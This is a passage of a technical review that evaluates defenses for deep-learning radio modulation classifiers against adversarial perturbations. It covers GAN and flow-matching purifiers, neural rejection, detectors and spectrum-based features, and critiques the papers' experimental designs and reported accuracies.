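Attackers can also design a perturbation to get past a fixed filter. Zhang, Ma and colleagues report in *Robust Generative Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Intelligent Modulation Recognition* that Ke, Wang and Huang (2024) confined a perturbation to a narrow frequency band so that a filter could not remove it.

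### Replacing the signal with a generated one

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator of artificial signals against a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. After training, the defender can search for a generated signal that closely matches the received one and classify that instead. The generator should be unable to reproduce the perturbation because it was trained only on clean signals.

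Shtaiwi, El Ouadrhiri and colleagues (2022), in *Mixture GAN For Modulation Classification Resiliency Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that a single generator sometimes failed to produce all the modulations. They therefore trained a separate generator Gᵢ for each modulation i. For a received signal r, the receiver searches for

min over i and h of ‖Gᵢ(h) − r‖²,

where h is the list of random numbers that the generator turns into a signal. The search uses gradient descent from several random starting points for each generator. The classifier then labels the best match.

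Each generator corresponds to a modulation, so the search classifies the signal when it chooses a generator, somewhat like the maximum likelihood rule. The network that follows can only confirm or change that choice. The search also adds computation because the receiver has to search all the generators for every signal, although Shtaiwi and colleagues write that the extra generators add no complexity because the training takes place offline. With 24 modulations, the receiver would have to search six times as many generators as with four.

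Shtaiwi and colleagues tested BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16QAM at an SNR of 30 dB, with 1,024 samples per signal. Without an attack or a defense, the classifier reached about 99% accuracy. When the attacker calculated FGSM perturbations on a substitute network, the defended system classified about 81% of signals correctly. For 8PSK, accuracy rose from 9% under attack to about 70% with the defense. These are easy conditions, with almost no noise, few classes and a single-step transfer attack. They do not report the defended system's accuracy without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the 19% error comes from the attack and how much from imperfect generators.

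The method adapts Defense-GAN, an image defense that Athalye and colleagues partly broke. They found that some of the generator's own outputs fooled the classifier, so even a perfect search for the output closest to the input would not have made the classifier safe. Their attack on the complete defense succeeded 45% of the time.

**Regenerating only suspicious signals.** Zhang, Ma and colleagues avoid the search by feeding the received signal directly to the generator. They train the generator on clean signals and their attacked versions, with a loss that favors outputs that are close to the clean signal and fool the discriminator.

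The generator's output G(r) differs from the received signal by r − G(r), which should contain most of the perturbation. The defense replaces this difference with random noise of the same power:

r′ = G(r) + noise.

Exchanging the difference for other noise does little harm to a clean signal, because the difference should then be mostly natural noise. If the signal was attacked, the exchange destroys the chosen directions of the perturbation. The noise strength adjusts to each signal, so the defender does not have to choose it in advance.

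The defense also contains a detector, which gives the received signal a suspicion score μ between 0 and 1, and two classifiers. One has trained on ordinary signals and the other on regenerated PGD examples. The final output is

(1 − μ) · f_ordinary(r) + μ · f_adversarial(r′).

A signal that raises no suspicion goes almost entirely to the ordinary classifier, without purification.

The experiment used the ten modulations of RML2016.10b, a companion to RML2016.10a, at an SNR of 10 dB. The attacker calculated perturbations on a group of three substitute networks. At ε = 0.0015 (an SPR of about 16.5 dB by the paper's conversion), the strongest attack lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy by 64.91%. The defense was 10.78% more accurate than adversarial training and 15.02% more accurate than training with Gaussian noise.

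The defense's reported clean accuracy is 99.63%, compared with 81.61% for adversarial training and 88.71% for noise training. But the test apparently included only signals that the undefended classifier had labeled correctly. The 99.63% therefore means that the classifier mislabeled 0.37% of those signals once the defense was added. It does not measure accuracy on the full dataset.

This result comes mostly from the detector, because clean signals largely bypass the purifier. The detector is also the obvious target. An attacker who knows the system could look for a perturbation that fools the ordinary classifier while keeping μ close to zero, so that the purifier hardly affects the classification. Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested only transfer attacks.

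**Purifying internal features.** *Design and Verification of Robust Modulation Recognition Framework Under Blind Adversarial Attacks* places an autoencoder before a trained classifier. The autoencoder suppresses unusual values in its middle layer by comparing each one with a threshold calculated from the layer's statistics, then keeps only the strongest values. It trains on clean signals in three stages. The loss first measures only reconstruction error, then adds a penalty for using many internal values, and finally adds a term that keeps the meaning of the purified signal close to that of the original.

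The tests used simulated signals from 12 digital modulations with multipath fading. Under white-box attacks meant to cause any wrong answer, accuracy was 83.4% with a convolutional classifier and 85.7% with a transformer. Under transfer attacks, it was 87.7% and 89.4%. The results table omits clean accuracy, so readers cannot tell from it how much purification reduces accuracy on unperturbed signals.

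In a further experiment, removing the autoencoder lowered accuracy under strong attacks by only 4.02% for the convolutional network and 2.36% for the transformer, so the autoencoder may contribute little. Either the classifiers already resisted these attacks fairly well, or the attacks were weak. The threshold and the selection of the strongest values could also block useful gradients, so a white-box test needs an attack designed to get around them.

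### A denoiser trained only on clean signals

Liu and colleagues argue that many reconstruction defenses do worse under strong attacks because errors build up across several encoding and decoding stages. They instead adapt JiT, an image generator that predicts the clean image directly, to restore a radio signal in one pass through a transformer.

The training program takes a clean signal x, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the signal with Gaussian noise n:

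xₜ = t · x + (1 − t) · n.

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean signal. The transformer receives xₜ and t, and outputs an estimate x_θ of the clean signal. The training method, called flow matching, compares velocities along the path from noise to signal. The true velocity is x − n, which equals (x − xₜ)/(1 − t). Replacing x with x_θ gives the predicted velocity, so the loss for one signal is

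‖x_θ − x‖² / (1 − t)².

An error at t = 0.85 therefore counts 44 times as much as the same error at t = 0. Training uses no attacked signals or modulation labels.

Liu and colleagues give the transformer the received signal, with no added noise, and a fixed start time, then pass its first estimate to the classifier. An image generator would instead start from noise and take many steps towards a clean image. Like their method, a speech defense called DAP adds no noise, but according to *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026), it runs the full denoising process and needs a large collection of attacked recordings for training.

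Liu and colleagues explain the method geometrically. A window of 1,024 samples is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, and they assume that clean signals lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions. An attack moves the signal off this surface, and the denoiser moves it back.

That picture only partly fits their data. The "clean" signals come from the part of RML2018.01a with an SNR of 10 dB, so they contain natural noise across all 2,048 dimensions. If the signals have a power of 1, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.22 in each I and Q value. The noise added in training at t = 0.85 has a standard deviation of 0.15, assuming that n has a standard deviation of 1. The denoiser is therefore learning to restore signals that already contain more noise than training adds.

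### Choosing the start time

The denoiser removes a lot of noise with an early start time, such as 0.700, and makes smaller corrections with a late one, such as 0.900. The table gives the accuracy of the classifier, a ResNet with 24 output classes, after denoising.

| Attack | Start time 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.69% | 53.50% | 70.00% | 80.39% |
| PGD, ε = 0.100 | 38.97% | 44.97% | 42.30% | 37.89% |
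| PGD, ε = 0.200 | 36.70% | 38.63% | 37.10% | 34.07% |
| MIM, ε = 0.100 | 39.40% | 39.23% | 34.60% | 29.50% |
| MIM, ε = 0.200 | 28.83% | 25.77% | 22.83% | 19.17% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 0.100 | 32.33% | 41.00% | 46.73% | 49.30% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 0.200 | 27.17% | 34.67% | 37.83% | 37.43% |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 34.22% | 50.46% | 60.12% | 71.50% |
| Carlini and Wagner, 9 iterations | 36.33% | 46.67% | 61.25% | 70.67% |

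MIM is an iterative attack that adds up past gradients to find perturbations that transfer well between networks. If the signals have a power of 1, the limits of 0.100 and 0.200 allow SPRs as low as about 17 and 11 dB.

In the first row, moving the start time from 0.900 to 0.800 raises accuracy under the weaker PGD attack by 7 points but lowers clean accuracy by 27 points. Stronger PGD perturbations also need an earlier start time. Of the times tested, 0.800 worked best for ε = 0.100 and 0.750 for ε = 0.200.

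These times correspond to more noise than the perturbation contains. With ε = 0.100, each value moves by at most 0.1, which matches the training noise at t = 0.900, but the best setting corresponds to twice that amount. This is probably because a calculated perturbation does much more damage than random noise of the same power, so the denoiser has to remove more of it.

Part of the accuracy loss on clean signals may come from a mismatch in scale. At t = 0.85, the training mixture contains the signal at 85% of its original amplitude, but in use the denoiser receives it at full amplitude, about 18% stronger than in training. At t = 0.700, the difference is 43%. The published procedure does not rescale the signal. Multiplying it by t before denoising would be easy to test and might recover some accuracy.

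Liu and colleagues do not report the undefended classifier's clean accuracy, so it is hard to judge how much the defense lowers it. That accuracy is probably above 80.39%, because accuracy was still rising at a start time of 0.900 and an ideal denoiser would leave the signal unchanged at t = 1. If so, a start time of 0.850 lowers clean accuracy by at least 10 points.

They fixed the setting at 0.850 to balance clean and robust accuracy when the attack is unknown. But they chose it after testing the same attacks, so the results at 0.850 may be slightly better than a defender could expect against new ones.

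The denoiser might also do worse in new radio conditions. Liu and colleagues tested it at one SNR on one dataset. Chen and Lu found that diffusion purifiers for images can hurt accuracy on inputs that differ slightly from the training data, such as photographs with altered colors, because they make those inputs more like the training data. A radio denoiser could similarly distort a signal that arrives through a channel not covered in training, even if the classifier would have labeled the original signal correctly.

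### The comparison with adversarial training

At a start time of 0.850, the denoiser beat adversarial training on clean signals and under every attack tested. Liu and colleagues report most of these gains as relative improvements. The denoiser's clean accuracy was 70.00%, a relative gain of 10.20%, which implies about 63.5% for the adversarially trained network. Under PGD the relative gain was at least 20.58%, so at ε = 0.100 the denoiser led by at least 7 percentage points.

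The denoiser outperformed adversarial training most on attacks that adversarial training had not used. After five DeepFool steps, the denoiser kept 60.12% accuracy and adversarial training kept 30.16%. After nine iterations of the Carlini and Wagner attack, the figures were 61.25% and 32.12%. Under MIM, the denoiser's smallest relative gain was 4.09%, or about one percentage point.

Training the denoiser took 1.21 GPU-hours, compared with 14.68 for adversarial training. This advantage is greatest if the classifier changes often, because the denoiser does not depend on it. However, the receiver has to run the denoiser, a six-layer transformer, before every classification, whereas adversarial training adds no work after deployment.

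The adversarial training in this comparison may also have performed worse than it could have. It used PGD with a limit of 0.16, which is an SPR of about 13 dB for signals with a power of 1. In the SafeAMC experiments, a ResNet trained at 15 dB had lower clean and robust accuracy than one trained with smaller perturbations, at 20 dB, so a smaller limit might have improved the results here too.

The DeepFool result needs particular care because Liu and colleagues set the attack to go only 0.01% further than necessary to change the target network's answer. The paper does not state which network they attacked when testing each defense. If they calculated the perturbations on the undefended classifier, almost any small change to the signal could undo them. The adversarially trained network would not have had this advantage if they attacked it directly. The gap between 60.12% and 30.16% may therefore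 reflect the difference between a transfer attack and a white-box attack more than a difference in robustness.

### Did the attacks target the denoiser?

Several results suggest that they did not. AutoAttack should do more damage than PGD, but at a start time of 0.850 and ε = 0.100, it leaves 46.73% accuracy and PGD leaves 42.30%. At a start time of 0.900, the gap grows to more than 11 points.

Raising PGD's limit also has surprisingly little effect. Doubling ε from 0.100 to 0.200 gives the attacker four times the power but lowers accuracy by only about 5 points. At a start time of 0.700, accuracy is slightly higher under the weaker PGD and MIM attacks than under no attack. The differences are small enough to be chance, but an attack calculated for the whole system should have clearly lowered accuracy.

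These results are consistent with perturbations computed on the classifier alone, and the paper describes no attack computed through the denoiser. MIM's strength is also consistent with this, since its perturbations are meant to transfer to other models. AutoAttack is designed to fool the specific network it attacks, so its perturbations might survive denoising less well than PGD's.

The experiments show that the denoiser removes much of the effect of perturbations aimed at a different system, which is useful against an attacker who has copied a public classifier and does not know what comes before it. They do not establish the accuracy against an attacker who knows about the denoiser. Such an attacker could use the same perturbations, so that accuracy can be no higher than the 34.60% measured under MIM for ε = 0.100, and no higher than 22.83% for ε = 0.200.

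A stronger test would run PGD against the denoiser and classifier together. The denoiser makes one pass through an ordinary transformer and uses no random numbers, so an attacker can calculate the exact gradient of the combined model. Each step would take longer than a step against the classifier alone, but the test would need far less computation than testing a many-step diffusion purifier.

On images, attacks designed for the whole system removed most of PixelDefend's reported accuracy and more than a third of DiffPure's. DiffPure adds random noise and takes many steps, which makes an attack harder to calculate. The radio denoiser does neither, so its accuracy under an attack designed for the whole system could be well below the 34.60% measured under MIM.

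## Can a receiver detect and reject perturbed signals?

A detector decides whether a received signal has been perturbed, so that the receiver can reject it instead of misclassifying it. Radio detectors catch many perturbations, but several also reject about 10% of clean signals. One of the strongest missed 32% of perturbed signals under one multi-step attack on the complete system and 10% to 20% under another. Rejecting a signal also leaves the receiver without knowing its modulation, which may be all the attacker wants.

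### Two errors, and why most alarms can be false

A detector can miss a perturbation or reject a clean signal. Most compare a score with a threshold, and with a stricter threshold they miss fewer attacks but reject more clean signals.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of perturbed signals and wrongly rejects 10% of clean ones, and an attacker perturbs one signal in 100. Of 10,000 signals, 100 carry a perturbation, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also rejects 990 of the 9,900 clean signals. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or 8%, are real. In general, the share of real alarms is

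qd / (qd + (1 − q)f),

where q is the share of signals that carry a perturbation, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean signals that it rejects. The table keeps d at 90%.

| Share of signals perturbed | Real alarms if f = 10% | Real alarms if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% |

An experiment with equal numbers of clean and perturbed signals corresponds to the top row, so its results can look much better than the same detector's results in a band where attacks are rare.

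The problem is smaller if the attacker perturbs every window of a long transmission. Out of 20 consecutive windows, the detector above would reject about two if all were clean and about 18 if all were perturbed. If the receiver raises an alarm only when it rejects at least ten of the 20, about seven in a million clean transmissions will trigger a false alarm. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a weak signal or an unfamiliar channel could cause a long run of rejections without any attacker.

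### Comparing batches of signals

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, tested two statistics that might reveal a perturbation. One is the peak-to-average power ratio (PAPR), the highest sample power in a window divided by the window's average power. Each modulation has a typical range of PAPR values, so if the classifier outputs QPSK but the PAPR values do not fit QPSK, the signal may have been perturbed.

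The other statistic is the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. Entropy is zero when the classifier is certain and highest when it considers all classes equally likely. A perturbation that only just changes the answer tends to leave the classifier unsure, which raises the entropy.

Both tests compare a batch of suspect signals with a batch of clean ones, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every value t, the test finds the share of each batch that lies at or below t. Its result is the largest difference between the two shares:

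D = maxₜ |F₁(t) − F₂(t)|.

The p-value is the probability that two batches from the same source would differ by at least D. For a p-value of 5%, D has to reach about 0.27 with two batches of 50 signals, but only 0.14 with two batches of 200. With three signals in each batch, even batches whose values do not overlap have a p-value of 10%, so the test could never raise an alarm at the 5% level.

The experiment used BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16QAM signals from RML2018.01a. An FGSM attack with ε = 0.1 lowered the classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to 48.2%. The table gives p-values, so a low value in a "perturbed" column means that the test detected the attack.

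| Modulation | PAPR, 50 perturbed | PAPR, 200 perturbed | PAPR, 50 clean | Entropy, 50 perturbed | Entropy, 50 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0.00003 | below 0.000001 | 0.004 | below 0.000001 | 0.67 |
| QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.00006 | 0.24 | below 0.000001 | 0.36 |
| 8PSK | 0.00007 | below 0.000001 | 0.36 | below 0.000001 | 0.16 |
| 16QAM | 0.24 | 0.014 | 0.51 | 0.000004 | 0.02 |

Entropy separated clean from perturbed signals better than peak-to-average power ratio (PAPR) did. PAPR did worst on 16QAM, whose points have different amplitudes, so the ratio depends heavily on which symbols a window contains.

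The clean columns compare two clean batches, and two of their eight p-values are below 5%, so a detector with that limit would have raised two false alarms. With so few comparisons, this may be chance. Establishing a false-alarm rate would take many repeated comparisons, because the p-value for two clean batches is about equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller incorrectly expect it to approach one.

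A batch test also cannot identify which signals are perturbed, and an attacker can weaken the evidence by perturbing only some of them. If a fully perturbed batch would give D = 0.6, perturbing one signal in three gives about 0.2, which is too low to raise an alarm with 50 signals. Collecting a batch may also take too long. The defender in this paper is a jammer that looks for BPSK because many packets begin with it, and the jammer has to react before the packet ends.

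Attenuation scales the peak and the average equally, so it leaves the PAPR unchanged. Reflections can change the ratio because they add up at some moments and cancel at others, although the paper extends the attenuation argument to all channels that are linear and constant over time. The radio channel may also shift the output probabilities of a classifier trained on clean signals, so a new location could trigger the entropy test without an attack. Neither this paper nor the follow-up by Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues, which also used sets of 50, measured this effect.

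All of these perturbations came from single-step FGSM attacks aimed only at the classifier. A multi-step attack can push a signal far into the wrong class, where the classifier is confident again and the entropy is low. An attacker who knows about the tests could also add a penalty for unusual entropy or PAPR to the attack's objective.

### How neural rejection works

Neural rejection judges each signal separately, so it needs no batch. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2021), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, adapted it from image recognition and present it as the first defense for modulation classifiers. It works as follows:

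1. The defender trains an ordinary classifier, here VT-CNN2.
2. The defender runs 10,000 training signals through it and records the features, meaning the values in its last layer before the output.
3. These features train a support vector machine (SVM), a second classifier that gives each modulation a score.
4. For a received signal, the SVM scores all 11 modulations. If the highest score is above a threshold, the receiver outputs that modulation. Otherwise it rejects the signal.

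For each class, the score of a feature vector ξ is

S(ξ) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖ξ − ξᵢ‖²) + b.

The ξᵢ are features of selected training signals, and yᵢ is +1 for signals of that class and −1 for others. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b, while γ controls how quickly a training signal's influence fades with distance. If a received signal is far from all training signals, the exponentials almost vanish and every score approaches its constant b, so a suitable threshold rejects the signal. An ordinary output layer can instead become more confident as the features move further away.

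The method relies on the effect of a perturbation growing as it passes through the network. Zhang and colleagues compared clean signals with perturbed and noisy versions at each layer. The difference caused by the perturbation increased from layer to layer, and by the last layer it was much larger than that caused by random noise of the same power.

They also trained VT-CNN2 differently. Label smoothing lowers the correct class in each training label from 100% to 90.91% and gives each of the ten other classes 0.91%, which discourages overconfidence. Gaussian noise added to the training signals makes the network less sensitive to small changes. The paper reports a noise variance of 0.003, but that would be about 100 times the signal power on the likely scale of RML2016.10a, so 0.003 is probably the standard deviation.

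To estimate the benefit, Zhang and colleagues divided the SVM's lead for the correct class by how fast a perturbation can reduce it. If the system were linear, the result would be the change in each I or Q value needed to cause an error. The average rose from 0.00113 to 0.00167 with the two additions, so by this estimate the attacker needs about 3.4 dB more power.

### What the first tests measured

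The 2021 test used 1,000 signals from RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. The threshold rejected 10% of the clean signals that the system would otherwise have classified correctly. The paper does not report overall clean accuracy, but for a classifier that is right 75% of the time, such a threshold would lower accuracy by 7.5 percentage points.

The white-box attack targeted the complete system, following the gradient through both the SVM and the network, but it took only one step. It succeeded only if the signal got a wrong label and a score above the threshold. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* lists results for nine modulations, leaving out those with a clean accuracy of 40% or less. Its accuracy figures count every rejected perturbed signal as correct.

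| Modulation | Undefended, SPR 20 dB | Neural rejection, SPR 20 dB | Undefended, SPR 10 dB | Neural rejection, SPR 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 64.4% | 65.5% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| QPSK | 1.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 8PSK | 1.2% | 54.4% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| 64QAM | 12.7% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 34.4% |
| CPFSK | 65.7% | 97.8% | 1.6% | 34.5% |
| PAM4 | 86.3% | 82.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% |
| Average of all nine | 42.7% | 73.8% | 6.8% | 31.9% |

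Counting rejections as correct favors the defense. A receiver that rejected everything would score 100% in this table. Some of the rejected signals would also have been rejected with no attacker present.

*A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea against a jammer that sends one fixed perturbation. The jammer calculates this perturbation from 50 signals. For each signal that is still classified correctly or rejected, it finds the smallest further change that gets the signal accepted under a wrong label, adds that change to the perturbation, and scales the total back to the permitted power.

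This attack was also white-box and covered the complete system. At an SPR of 10 dB, neural rejection was almost 20 percentage points more accurate than the undefended network, over ten repetitions on 5,490 signals with an SNR of 10 dB. The threshold again rejected 10% of correctly classified clean signals, and the paper doesn't report overall clean accuracy. A universal perturbation is also easier to defend against than one fitted to each signal.

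### Combining rejection with adversarial training

*A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense*, from the same group, replaces random noise and fixed-level label smoothing with adversarial training whose strength varies by signal. This training should move the classes further apart in the feature layer, leaving more space between them where the SVM rejects signals. A plot of the features shows clearer separation.

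*A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* reports 75.5% accuracy on clean signals without rejection and 78.7% when the receiver rejects 10% of them. The higher figure probably counts only accepted signals, because rejecting signals cannot by itself make more of them correct. The receiver would then correctly classify about 71% of all clean signals (0.9 × 78.7%), compared with 74.5% for the undefended network. The paper's conclusion that the defense does not sacrifice clean accuracy would hold only for the signals that the receiver accepts.

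Under white-box PGD against the complete system at an SPR of 20 dB, the hybrid defense was about 12% more accurate than the earlier neural rejection system and 30% more accurate than an adversarially retrained network. An autoencoder that flags signals it reproduces badly did far worse, with 10% accuracy when the attack took the autoencoder into account.

The PGD test may still be too weak, because the SVM can mask gradients. With the paper's γ of 0.01, the exponential in the score falls from 0.37 at a distance of 10 from a training signal to 0.0001 at a distance of 30, so the gradient nearly disappears far from all the training signals. The attack stops when its objective hardly changes, so it may stop inside the rejection region even though a successful perturbation exists. An attack that moves the signal's features towards those of a genuine signal from the wrong class would avoid this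 problem, because the distance between the two sets of features has a useful gradient everywhere.

### A detector inside the transformer

*Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) combines the detector and the classifier in one network. A vision transformer cuts the signal into short patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token. It uses an additional token, which collects information from all the patches, to choose the modulation. Zhang and colleagues add an adversarial indicator token, which feeds a separate output that classifies the signal as clean or perturbed.

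The loss during its adversarial training is

0.1 × classification loss + 0.9 × detection loss,

so training puts most of the weight on recognising perturbations. SHAP-AFT also uses a trained detector, but as a separate network that sends suspicious signals to a different classifier.

The tests used 1,000 clean and 1,000 perturbed signals from RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. The white-box attacks targeted both the classifier and the detector, and stopped only when the predicted modulation was wrong and the detector output "clean". Under PGD, the detector caught 80% of the perturbed signals at an SPR of 20 dB and 68% at 10 dB. Under a single-step attack, it caught 85% at 20 dB and 89% at 10 dB. It also caught 80% to 90% under BIM, another multi-step attack, and 87% under PGD on a second dataset with fading and impulsive noise. The other defenses in the comparison caught less than 10% in both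 cases.

At 10 dB, PGD got almost every signal past the 2021 neural rejection system, whereas single-step attacks had failed on about a third of signals in the system's original test. The earlier results therefore depended heavily on the attack being weak. The 2025 comparison did not include the hybrid defense.

At an SPR of 20 dB, overall accuracy under PGD was about 10% higher than with an adversarially trained transformer and 26% higher than with neural rejection. These figures pool clean and perturbed signals and count detected perturbations as correct, so they do not show clean accuracy or the rejection rate separately. Without the rejection rate, readers cannot tell how many false alarms the detector would raise.

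Some details of the attack also make its strength uncertain. The printed PGD algorithm raises the loss for the label "perturbed", which helps the signal escape detection. But the accompanying text gives the label as "clean", and raising that loss would make the perturbation easier to detect. The attack always uses the full permitted power, although a weaker perturbation might be harder to detect. It also gives the classifier's and detector's losses equal weight, so it may keep raising the classifier's loss after the classifier is already wrong, instead of focusing on evading the detector. The 32% of perturbed signals that the detector missed at 10 dB is therefore best read as a minimum.

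The design processes 1,000 signals in 0.21 seconds, the same as a transformer without the indicator token, while neural rejection takes 2.43 seconds.

### Prediction sets

A detector can also check whether several modulations are plausible. *Conformal Shield* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes instead of one. The receiver scores each candidate modulation as −log p, where p is the classifier's probability for that modulation. It keeps the candidate unless the score is unusually high compared with the scores of the correct classes in held-out clean signals. With the error level at 10%, the set is meant to contain the correct modulation for at least 90% of clean signals.

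Wen and colleagues expected a perturbation to raise the probability of several wrong classes without making one of them dominant, which would enlarge the set. On RML2016.10a signals at an SNR of 16 dB, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack enlarged the set, and stronger perturbations enlarged it more. Single-step FGSM and weak perturbations had little effect. For those cases, the receiver combines scores from all windows of a longer signal. The combined scores shifted noticeably even at an SPR of 20 dB.

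The paper does not report detection or false-alarm rates based on these shifts. The attacker knew the classifier's weights but did not target the prediction set, and the experiment included only modulations that the classifier recognised well. An attacker who knew about the set could perturb a signal so that the classifier confidently chose the wrong modulation. The set would then contain only that modulation and look normal. The 90% guarantee does not prevent this, because it applies only when new signals come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

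### Attacks designed to stay unnoticed

Some attacks make the perturbation look like noise. Bahramali and colleagues trained theirs to resemble Gaussian noise. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs* (2023) describes a generator that also accounts for the channel and produces a new perturbation for each transmission, so that it resembles channel noise. Such attacks are meant to evade detectors that examine the waveform, but they may not fool a detector that examines the classifier's features, because even noise-like perturbations affect those features in unusual ways.

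Other attacks reduce the number of suspicious attempts. *Detection Tolerant Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Automatic Modulation Classification With Deep Learning* (2022) describes a transfer attack whose substitute network learns from the labels that the target gives to the attacker's own signals. Before the attack, the substitute estimates how likely each perturbed signal is to fool the target, and the attacker discards those unlikely to succeed.

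This filtering raised the rate at which perturbations transferred to the target by more than 20% compared with related attacks. *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models* reports that the filtering also greatly reduces the number of queries to the target. Fewer failed attempts give a defender less to notice, but the 20% figure reflects classifier errors and doesn't measure how often a detector misses the perturbation. The attacker also needs the target's labels, which a receiver that only listens does not reveal.

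### What happens after a rejection

One option for a receiver that rejects a signal is to wait for another window, which helps if the rejected signal was clean. If the receiver rejects each clean window independently with 10% probability, it rejects two in a row only 1% of the time. Waiting does not help against a transmitter that perturbs its entire signal.

The receiver can instead try another method on the signals it rejects. Zhang and colleagues suggest classifiers based on higher-order statistics, which summarise the shape of the signal's distribution. A slow method is more practical here because it runs only on rejected signals. The receiver can also alert an operator, although most alerts would be false if attacks are rare. At the very least, rejecting a signal avoids wasting computation on decoding it with the wrong modulation.

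However, an eavesdropper that rejects a signal still fails to identify its modulation. Randomized smoothing has the same weakness when it abstains. In the indicator-token results at an SPR of 10 dB, the detector caught 68% of the PGD signals and the other 32% passed with a wrong label, so the receiver classified practically none correctly. The defense avoided many wrong answers, but a transmitter trying to hide its modulation would have succeeded nearly every time.

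An attacker should also need less power to make the receiver reject a signal than to make it accept a wrong label. To cause a rejection, the attacker only has to push the highest score below the threshold, without raising any other score above it. The neural rejection tests count a rejection as a success for the defender, so they do not measure the power needed to cause one.

If a cognitive radio treats a channel as occupied whenever it rejects a signal, an attacker can keep it from transmitting by causing rejections. If it treats the channel as free, it may interfere with a legitimate user. An attacker could also trigger alarms until the operator loosens the detection threshold, then send perturbations that the original threshold would have caught.

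## Do other signal features and combined receivers stop the attack?

A perturbation calculated for a network that uses I/Q samples often fails against a classifier that uses a different input, such as the signal's spectrum. A receiver that combines several classifiers can therefore withstand an attacker who prepared for only one of them. In one test, a mixed group of networks kept 90.53% accuracy under an attack that lowered a single network's accuracy to 22.23%. But the attacker in that test didn't know what inputs the receiver's networks used or how they were built. When Maroto and colleagues directly attacked a classifier that used hand-designed features, it did worse than ordinary networks.

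### What else can a classifier read?

The simplest alternative is the spectrum. The discrete Fourier transform turns a window of ℓ samples x[0] to x[ℓ−1] into ℓ frequency values:

X[p] = Σₖ x[k] · e^(−j2πpk/ℓ).

Each X[p] is a complex number that gives the strength and phase of one frequency. A window of 128 I/Q samples becomes 128 pairs of real numbers, so the same network designs can take either the samples or the X[p] values as input.

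Higher-order cumulants summarise the shape of a constellation in a few averages. One common cumulant, which Triaridis, Doumanidis and colleagues, in *MM-Net*, feed to a network alongside images of the constellation, is

C₄₂ = E[|r|⁴] − |E[r²]|² − 2 · (E[|r|²])²,

where r is a received sample written as a complex number and E is the average over the window. With an average power of 1 and no noise, C₄₂ is −2 for BPSK, −1 for QPSK, −0.68 for 16QAM and −0.62 for 64QAM. It is also −1 for 8PSK, so a classifier needs further cumulants to tell that from QPSK. According to *Accuracy Analysis of Feature-Based Automatic Modulation Classification via Deep Neural Network*, eighth-order cumulants help with dense constellations but take more computation. Cumulants appeal to radio engineers because Gaussian noise has a C₄₂ of zero and the cumulants of independent signals add. Noise therefore leaves C₄₂ unchanged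 on average.

Cyclostationary features use the regular timing of a signal. A transmitter sends symbols at a fixed rate, so some of the signal's statistics rise and fall at that rate even though the data look random. *Spectrum Sensing and Signal Identification with Deep Learning* (2020) measures this with the cyclic autocorrelation function,

R^α(τ) = (1/T₀) ∫ E[r(t + τ/2) · r*(t − τ/2)] · e^(−j2παt) dt,

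where the integral covers one period T₀, τ is a delay, r* is the complex conjugate of r, and α is the frequency of the repetition. The function is large only where α matches a rhythm in the signal, such as its symbol rate. *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* (2026) describes these features as highly robust at low SNR, but that is robustness to noise, and the attack experiments below do not include them.

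A likelihood test, such as the maximum likelihood rule described earlier, uses no learned features at all.

### Do perturbations carry over from samples to spectrum?

In *Frequency-based Automated Modulation Classification in the Presence of Adversaries*, Sahay, Brinton and Love (2020) trained pairs of networks with the same design, one on I/Q samples and one on spectra. They used CPFSK, GFSK, PAM4 and QPSK signals from RML2016.10b at an SNR of 18 dB. The attacker knew the structure and weights of the I/Q network but nothing about the one trained on spectra.

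Without an attack, a convolutional network using I/Q samples classified 98.92% of signals correctly, and one using spectra classified 99.19% correctly. FGSM lowered the I/Q network's accuracy to 23.58%, but the frequency network still scored 76.81% on the same perturbed signals. Under BIM, the I/Q network scored 20.56% and the frequency network 73.47%. In most of its remaining errors, the frequency network confused PAM4 and QPSK.

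The strength of these attacks is uncertain. The perturbation has 2% of the signal's power (an SPR of 17 dB) according to the paper's text, but 0.04% (34 dB) according to its formula. The 17 dB value is more plausible, because an I/Q network of the same design still scored 39.14% under FGSM at an SPR of 13 dB in the follow-up paper.

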